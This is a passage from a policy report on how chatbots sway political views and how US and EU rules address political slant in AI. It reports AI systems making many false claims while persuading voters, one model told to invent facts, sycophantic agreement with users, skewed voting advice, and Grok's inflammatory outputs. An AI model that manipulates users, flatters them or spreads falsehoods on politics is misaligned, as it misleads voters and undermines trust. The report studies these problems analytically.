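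Two much larger projects appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in December 2025. The *Science* paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 91,000 conversations in which tens of thousands of British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. The models were instructed to argue for a given position. Across conditions, a conversation moved people an average of 9.4 points towards that position on a 100-point scale. Talking to a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by the same model.

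A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36 to 42 per cent of the original change.

Telling the model about the user's views and background added only about 0.4 points to the effect, while a prompt telling it to supply facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. The small gain from personal information is relevant to fears that chatbots will exploit what they know about a person's politics.

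Many of those facts were wrong. The researchers checked the models' claims with an AI fact-checker, which they had compared with human professionals. Overall, it rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the share was 62 per cent when the prompt asked for information and 78 per cent under other prompts. When the researchers combined the most persuasive settings, the estimated effect rose to 15.9 points and nearly 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate.

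The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. One model explicitly instructed to make things up made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. More likely, the number of claims persuades people, and a model that makes many claims quickly gets more of them wrong.

The *Nature* study, *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American, 2025 Canadian or 2025 Polish election. More than 2,000 people took part in the American experiment. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by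 about 1.5 points, and the effects in Canada and Poland were around 10 points.

These effects are larger than those researchers usually find for video advertisements, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the change remained after more than a month. Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the chatbots' factual claims were less accurate when they supported right-wing positions. A chatbot that argues for the right may therefore leave its users with more false beliefs than one that argues for the left, even if their makers told both to be truthful.

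*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive in text conversations than ordinary people, winners of a persuasion contest, and elite debaters, including four world champions.

### From experiments to ordinary use

The closest evidence on chatbots with a mild, unintended slant comes from a 2024 experiment by Potter and colleagues. In it, 935 registered American voters discussed the presidential candidates with models that had no instruction to favour either. The Democratic candidate's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 points. Bianchi and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that even short conversations can move voters. The Yale-led research on GPT-4o's historical summaries also found that an unintended slant can shift opinions.

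But participants in such studies talk about politics because researchers ask them to. In the *Science* study, people were paid for at least two exchanges and averaged seven exchanges over nine minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose such demanding political conversations in daily life. Participants in the *Nature* study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes. Users of ordinary chatbots get no such warning, which could make them easier to influence, or may simply mean that they meet less persuasion.

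A slanted chatbot's effect on an election depends heavily on how many voters talk to it about politics. As a rough calculation, suppose one voter in ten has a conversation as persuasive as the pro-Harris one a month before an election, and a third of the effect lasts until the vote. The average change across all voters would be 0.1 × 3.9 ÷ 3 = 0.13 points on the 100-point scale. That would matter only in an extremely close race, and an ordinary chatbot's slant should have a smaller effect than deliberate advocacy. But people may use the same chatbot for years, and no experiment has measured the effect of such long use.

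Sycophancy complicates the estimate further, because a model cannot move conservatives to the left while it is agreeing with them. Its slant is likely to have the most influence on users who have no firm view or have not revealed one.

### Voting advice

People who ask a chatbot which party to vote for invite it to influence them. Before the Dutch election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral. *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) reports that the authority gave the chatbots 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and compared their advice with that of two established online voting guides.

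Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots recommended the far-right Party for Freedom or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in 56 per cent of cases, and that one chatbot did so more than 80 per cent of the time. Voters had elected 15 parties to the Dutch parliament, so if each party had the same number of profiles, a chatbot that matched every profile to its party would have named these two in only about 13 per cent of cases. The chatbots almost never recommended several other parties, including the Christian Democrats (CDA), even to users whose views matched those parties exactly.

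This is a serious failure, but it is not a left-wing slant. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the Party for Freedom received 30 per cent of the recommendations and GroenLinks-PvdA 25 per cent. In the parliamentary voting test, though, older models had agreed with the Party for Freedom less than with almost any other party. A model's apparent politics are therefore a poor guide to its voting advice, probably because it infers the user's side and names a party it associates with that side.

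Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, thinks the chatbots picked a large party on the user's side as a safe choice and could not tell similar parties apart. His explanation fits most of the results, but not the surprisingly frequent recommendations of JA21, a young right-wing party with much less press coverage.

A Danish test using data from February and March 2026 found a similar pattern. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers*, a team led by Stephanie Brandl built fictitious voters from the answers real candidates gave to a newspaper's voting quiz. The models recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the free-market Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never recommended the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as a first choice.

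All three neglected parties are on the right, so the errors in Denmark may have hurt the right more. But the Liberal Alliance is also on the right, which suggests that some of those voters went to a neighbouring party rather than to the left. The announcement gives no percentages, so it is impossible to say how large the imbalance was. The selection of voters may also have contributed, since candidates tend to have more consistent views than their voters.

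Both tests recorded what chatbots recommend to invented voters, and neither tracked real ones. In the Dutch election, the centrist party D66, which the chatbots had seldom recommended, narrowly came first, and the Christian Democrats rose from 5 seats to 18. Both parties might have done even better without the chatbots' advice, so these results don't prove that it was harmless. Researchers could measure its effect by encouraging a random half of a group of undecided voters to consult a chatbot, then asking both halves how they voted.

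## Government rules on political neutrality in AI

Governments have begun to make rules about political slant in AI, although nobody yet knows how much harm it does in ordinary use. The US government has mostly set conditions for the models it buys. The European Union requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose to public debate.

### The executive order

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which limits federal agencies to language models developed according to two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and express uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or conflicting. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires a model to be nonpartisan and not to "manipulate responses in favor of ideological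 dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order also forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find them.

Trump's order gives three examples of political bias in AI, and in all three the model leaned left. One is recognisably Gemini's images of racially diverse Founding Fathers. None involves Grok, which had called itself "MechaHitler" 15 days before he signed the order. The order's ban covers partisan judgments from either side.

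Whether a slant breaks that ban depends on what the developer intended and what users can see. The table applies the ban's wording to cases from earlier in the report. The last column is one reading, not an official ruling.

| Case | Deliberate? | Readily visible to users? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left lean caused by human raters' preferences | No | No | Not covered |
| Grok told to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump (February 2025) | Yes, by an employee | No | Banned |
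| Grok told not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims (July 2025) | Yes | Yes, in xAI's published prompts | Allowed |
| Gemini's racially diverse Nazi soldiers (2024) | The tuning was | No | Covered only if an agency extends the rule to image tools |

The ban would therefore not cover much of the left lean that researchers have measured, and it would allow an openly partisan prompt. An agency could still reject a model of either kind, because the principle also requires models to be neutral in general. But the order does not define neutrality, and it gives outsiders no right to enforce the order in court.

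### What the budget office requires

Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, gave agencies their instructions on 11 December 2025. The memo, known as M-26-04, repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must request four things from anyone selling them a language model:

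- the developer's policy on acceptable use
- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, known risks and test scores
- tutorials or other resources for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, such as a general inbox

Large developers already publish most of this for their ordinary customers. Nothing on the list has to include a test of political slant.

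An agency can request more information if it thinks the use calls for it, for instance when the public will talk to the chatbot. It can ask for system prompts, details of content filters, a list of training work done abroad, and the results of bias tests. Vought gives the example of testing with paired prompts on political topics, the method Anthropic uses. He also lets agencies ask about changes a developer made to comply with any government other than the federal one, which would include California and the European Union.

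The memo sets no minimum number of prompt pairs and no pass mark, and it does not require an independent grader. If a vendor reports that its model treated both prompts alike in 98 per cent of pairs, the agency has to decide whether that is good enough and whether equal treatment was the right standard. Contracts should make the requirements a condition of payment, so that an agency can dismiss a vendor that refuses to correct a violation.

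Hickok (2026) criticised the memo in the online journal Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Both criticisms are fair. Even a vendor that tests honestly can choose the test on which its model does best. Agencies need to add the new terms to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", though before extending them at the latest.

The memo also has large exceptions. It encourages agencies to apply the principles to national security systems but does not require them to. For free open-source models, agencies need only do their own checks, and a contractor's incidental use of AI is exempt.

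Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Energy Department issued its letter to contracting staff on 8 May (DOE, 2026). The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

### The purchasing agency's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many other agencies use, had to turn these principles into contract terms. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was meant for every contract for AI capabilities. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, date that draft to 6 March and its replacement to 17 June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June version limited what a vendor would pay for removing a rejected model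 and gave the vendor written notice and a chance to fix problems before dismissal.

Companies still objected. Many federal contractors resell or build on a model that somebody else trained, and a trade coalition told GSA that such firms "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". The coalition's point is strong, because a reseller can add a system prompt but cannot find out which answers the original raters preferred. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that the software company Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

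GSA released the final clause at the end of September 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that it removed the ban on embedding partisan judgments and most references to "unbiased AI principles". A contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective on factual questions. This is easier to meet than the order's flat requirement, because a contractor that makes reasonable efforts and fails has still complied.

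The government still kept considerable power. It may run automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. It may also suspend the model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had dealt with the problem. Vendors have seven days to report any significant change that makes the model's output materially more biased. If the government dismisses a vendor for cause, the vendor's share of the removal costs is capped at 25 per cent of the order's value, so a vendor with a $4 million order would pay at most $1 million.

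GSA's clause still requires contractors to supply documents and test methods relating to the "unbiased AI principles" on request, as Will (2026) points out in *‘Hallelujah’*. The clause no longer lists those principles, so a vendor would have to look them up in the executive order.

The clause took effect on 19 October as a deviation from GSA's normal regulations, and a formal rule is due to follow. The clause applies when a language model is a material feature of the purchase and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Contractors must report a material violation within 72 hours.

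### The Pentagon's templates

The Pentagon issued guidance to its buyers on 20 October. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes three templates: a form for the office that needs the software to choose how much information to demand, standard wording for the invitation to bid, and wording for the contract. John Tenaglia, the official who signed the memo, said compliance with the White House directives was mandatory but let each part of the department adapt the wording to the risk. Two branches of the military could therefore ask the same company for different evidence about the same model.

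| Text | What the vendor must do | Who judges | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Supply a truthful, nonpartisan model | The agency | Dismissal, with removal costs |
| M-26-04, December 2025 | Supply four kinds of document, and more if asked | The agency | Dismissal if it refuses to correct a violation |
| GSA clause, autumn 2026 | Make "reasonable efforts" at accuracy and accept government tests | The government, with tests it chooses | Suspension at any time; removal costs capped at 25% of the order |
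| Pentagon memo, October 2026 | Supply the documents the buying office selects | The buying office | Depends on the contract |

In every row of the table, the government agency buying the model decides whether it complies. A dismissed contractor can challenge the decision before a contract appeals board or the Court of Federal Claims, but that takes time, and the government does not have to keep using the model in the meantime.

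### A test without a pass mark

The right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" matters more than it may seem to, because the clause, as Will describes it, gives no acceptable rate. Suppose a good model adds an unrequested political remark to one answer in 200, and that its answers are independent. The chance that a test of *n* prompts finds at least one such remark is:

1 − 0.995ⁿ

The chance of finding at least one such remark is about 39 per cent with 100 prompts and over 99 per cent with 1,000. An official could therefore keep testing until a remark turned up to justify suspending this vendor, or stop early to protect it. To prevent that, the government would have to set the number of prompts and the permitted rate of remarks in advance, and use the same test on every company's model.

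Someone also has to decide which remarks count as ideology. If a user asks why a neighbourhood is poor and the model mentions past housing discrimination, one official may call that relevant history and another may call it ideology. The order's preamble makes the second reading easier because it lists "systemic racism" among the concepts it says DEI brings into AI. But leaving out well-documented discrimination would violate the truth-seeking principle.

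### The argument for setting terms

The order's central argument is that the government has an obligation "not to procure models that sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". Put that way, the argument is hard to disagree with, since an agency that buys a chatbot to explain tax forms has good reason to keep party politics out of the answers. The Hatch Act has restricted what federal employees may do for a party or candidate since 1939, and taxpayers could reasonably expect similar limits on software that does some of the same work.

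Defenders can also point out that the government, like any customer, may set terms for what it buys. A company that dislikes the terms can decline the contract and still sell the same model to everyone else. In his order, Trump acknowledges this limit by saying that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market.

Vice-President Vance made a much broader complaint on 1 December 2026, at Samford University in Alabama. He said he wanted "the people building these technologies to succeed" (quoted in Molloy). But he alleged that the creators of nearly every major model hold progressive and secular views and build them into the model's answers, according to Webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026). *Vance warns of political bias in AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that he presented this bias as a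 threat to free speech.

Vance is right that most popular models lean left by default, but his explanation of the cause is much less certain, as the section on how slant arises discusses. Purchasing rules are also a poor remedy for the problem he describes, because he is concerned about the general public, but the rules protect federal employees and people who use government chatbots. A developer could satisfy an agency with a special system prompt and leave its public product unchanged. M-26-04 lists customisable instructions among the controls that agencies may ask about. Such a prompt could work reasonably well, as it did in the study by Westwood and colleagues.

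### Vague terms and political pressure

Critics of the rules mostly accept that agencies should check models for bias. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Will that it was hard to criticise testing for bias, but that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". She worried the phrase could become an excuse to refuse to work with particular companies. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted GSA's cuts with "Hallelujah" and said they showed how unworkable the original requirement was.

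Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, said the final clause was better balanced than the drafts but could still be "broadly interpreted by an administration who wants to advance a certain ...". Conservatives have as much reason as liberals to worry about this, because the next administration will inherit the same contracts if GSA's formal rule keeps the wording. A Democratic official could decide that doubts about climate change or a traditional view of marriage were unsolicited ideological content.

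If officials can suspend a model without giving a reason, a vendor with a large government contract may train its model to avoid answers that would annoy them, even without being told to, because that is the safest way to keep the contract. Nobody has measured whether this has happened. It could be tested fairly easily by running the same paired prompts on the government and public versions of a model before and after a change of administration.

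### Free-speech limits

The First Amendment restricts the government much more as a regulator than as a buyer. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a state may not force social media companies to change their mix of posts just to achieve what it considers a better ideological balance. A law requiring every chatbot to be politically neutral would probably face the same objection, although the Court has not decided how far a model's output counts as its developer's speech.

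Government buyers have more freedom, but it has limits. In a 2013 case about grants to fight AIDS, the Supreme Court held that the government may define the programme it pays for but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside that programme. By that logic, an agency can insist on a neutral chatbot for its own staff but could not make the contract depend on changes to the chatbot the company sells to the public.

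The government also may not use its purchasing power to punish a critic. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Trump administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic when it banned the company's products across the government and labelled it a supply-chain risk. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) quotes her as saying that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". She added that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". The dispute was about safeguards on military uses, but her distinction between choosing a vendor and punishing a critic should also matter in disputes over political bias. An agency may reject a model because its answers are biased, but the company has a case if the agency uses bias as a pretext for punishing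 an executive's opinions.

### The objection about Grok

Molloy replies to Vance that Musk's is the best-documented case of an owner pushing politics into a chatbot, calling him "the one guy who's been caught doing it". Public Citizen and other campaign groups made a similar argument in August 2025, when they urged the budget office to keep Grok out of federal agencies, arguing that it failed the order's principles. GSA nevertheless agreed the next month to offer Grok to agencies for 42 cents per agency.

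On 31 August 2026, Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on the Pentagon's AI portal, GenAI.mil, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Tenaglia issued his templates seven weeks later. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, offers a separate version of Grok called Grok for Government.

The critics have a point, because few examples of "unsolicited ideological content" are clearer than Grok's remarks about "white genocide" in conversations about baseball. If the government applied its rule evenly, it would have examined Grok closely before buying it. But a failure in 2025 does not show that the government version is slanted in 2026, and even in 2025 the business version did much better than the public one in the New York Times's test. Whether the administration has favoured Grok depends on what documents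 and test results it demanded from each vendor, and publishing them would do much to settle the question.

### State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission

States can also challenge political bias under consumer protection laws, which cover chatbots that the public uses. In July 2025 Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded internal records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. He complained that their chatbots had ranked Trump last when asked to rank the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. He argued that the companies present their chatbots as sources of neutral fact, so a slanted answer could deceive consumers.

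The evidence was thin and apparently came from a test published by a conservative website, in which Microsoft's Copilot had declined to rank the presidents. A ranking of presidents is also an opinion, and the user had asked for one. Bailey would have had a better case if a company had advertised its chatbot as politically neutral while its own tests showed otherwise, because a court could then compare a factual claim with the evidence.

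Investigations can put pressure on a company even if it has done nothing wrong, because responding to them is expensive. In May 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order against Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general who later ran against Talarico. The court found that his investigation of Media Matters, a progressive group that had criticised X, was probably retaliation. That August a judge relied on similar grounds to block a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demand for the group's records. A chatbot developer that received a demand like Bailey's could cite both decisions, but it would have to show that the official wanted to punish its speech.

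The FTC's 2025 inquiry into alleged censorship concerned people whom platforms had removed or hidden, not chatbot answers. In December 2025, on the day the budget office issued M-26-04, Trump signed another order that told the FTC to explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". He mainly targeted Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force models to give false results. In neither step did the government accuse a company of political slant, but the order shows how the administration's idea of truth-seeking could spread from government purchasing to general consumer law, which applies to companies whether or not they sell to the government.

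### The European Union's risk assessments

The EU's Digital Services Act does not require platforms or chatbots to be politically neutral. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These companies must assess every year whether their services could harm, among other things, "civic discourse and electoral processes", freedom of expression and media pluralism. They must then take reasonable and proportionate steps against any risks they find, pay for an independent audit and publish the results. The European Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

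This law covers unintended effects as well as intended ones. If X's feed favours the AfD because AfD supporters click more, X still has to consider the effect on an election, whereas the American ban on encoded judgments would not apply. X does not automatically break the law if one party gains, but it has to show that it looked for the problem and responded sensibly. The company assesses itself first, as vendors do under M-26-04, but an auditor and the Commission then check its work, and approved researchers can request data.

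"Civic discourse" is about as vague as "ideological neutrality", and the Commission is a political body. American conservatives, including Vance, have accused it of using the law to censor the right. In December 2025 the US State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the country. Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, which offers some protection, but a company may change its product long before a court rules.

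The European Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act has so far dealt little with political slant. The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in December 2024 over risks to Romania's presidential election. A year later it issued its first fine under the law, €120 million against X, for misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers. In January 2026 it began an investigation of Grok that mainly concerned sexualised images, and extended an older investigation of X to cover the company's plan to rank posts with Grok. Poland had said in July 2025 that it would report Grok to the Commission for insulting Prime Minister Donald Tusk and other politicians.

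The EU's Digital Services Act was written for platforms and does not fit chatbots well. It covers Grok as part of X, but ChatGPT would have to be designated separately, probably as a search engine. In autumn 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function, well above the threshold for designation, and the Commission began to consider whether to designate it. The maker of a designated chatbot must assess risks such as the lopsided voting advice that the Dutch data protection authority found, even if the bias is unintended. The EU's AI Act does not fill this gap for chatbots that are not designated, because it treats a system as high-risk for its political influence only if someone intends it to influence votes.
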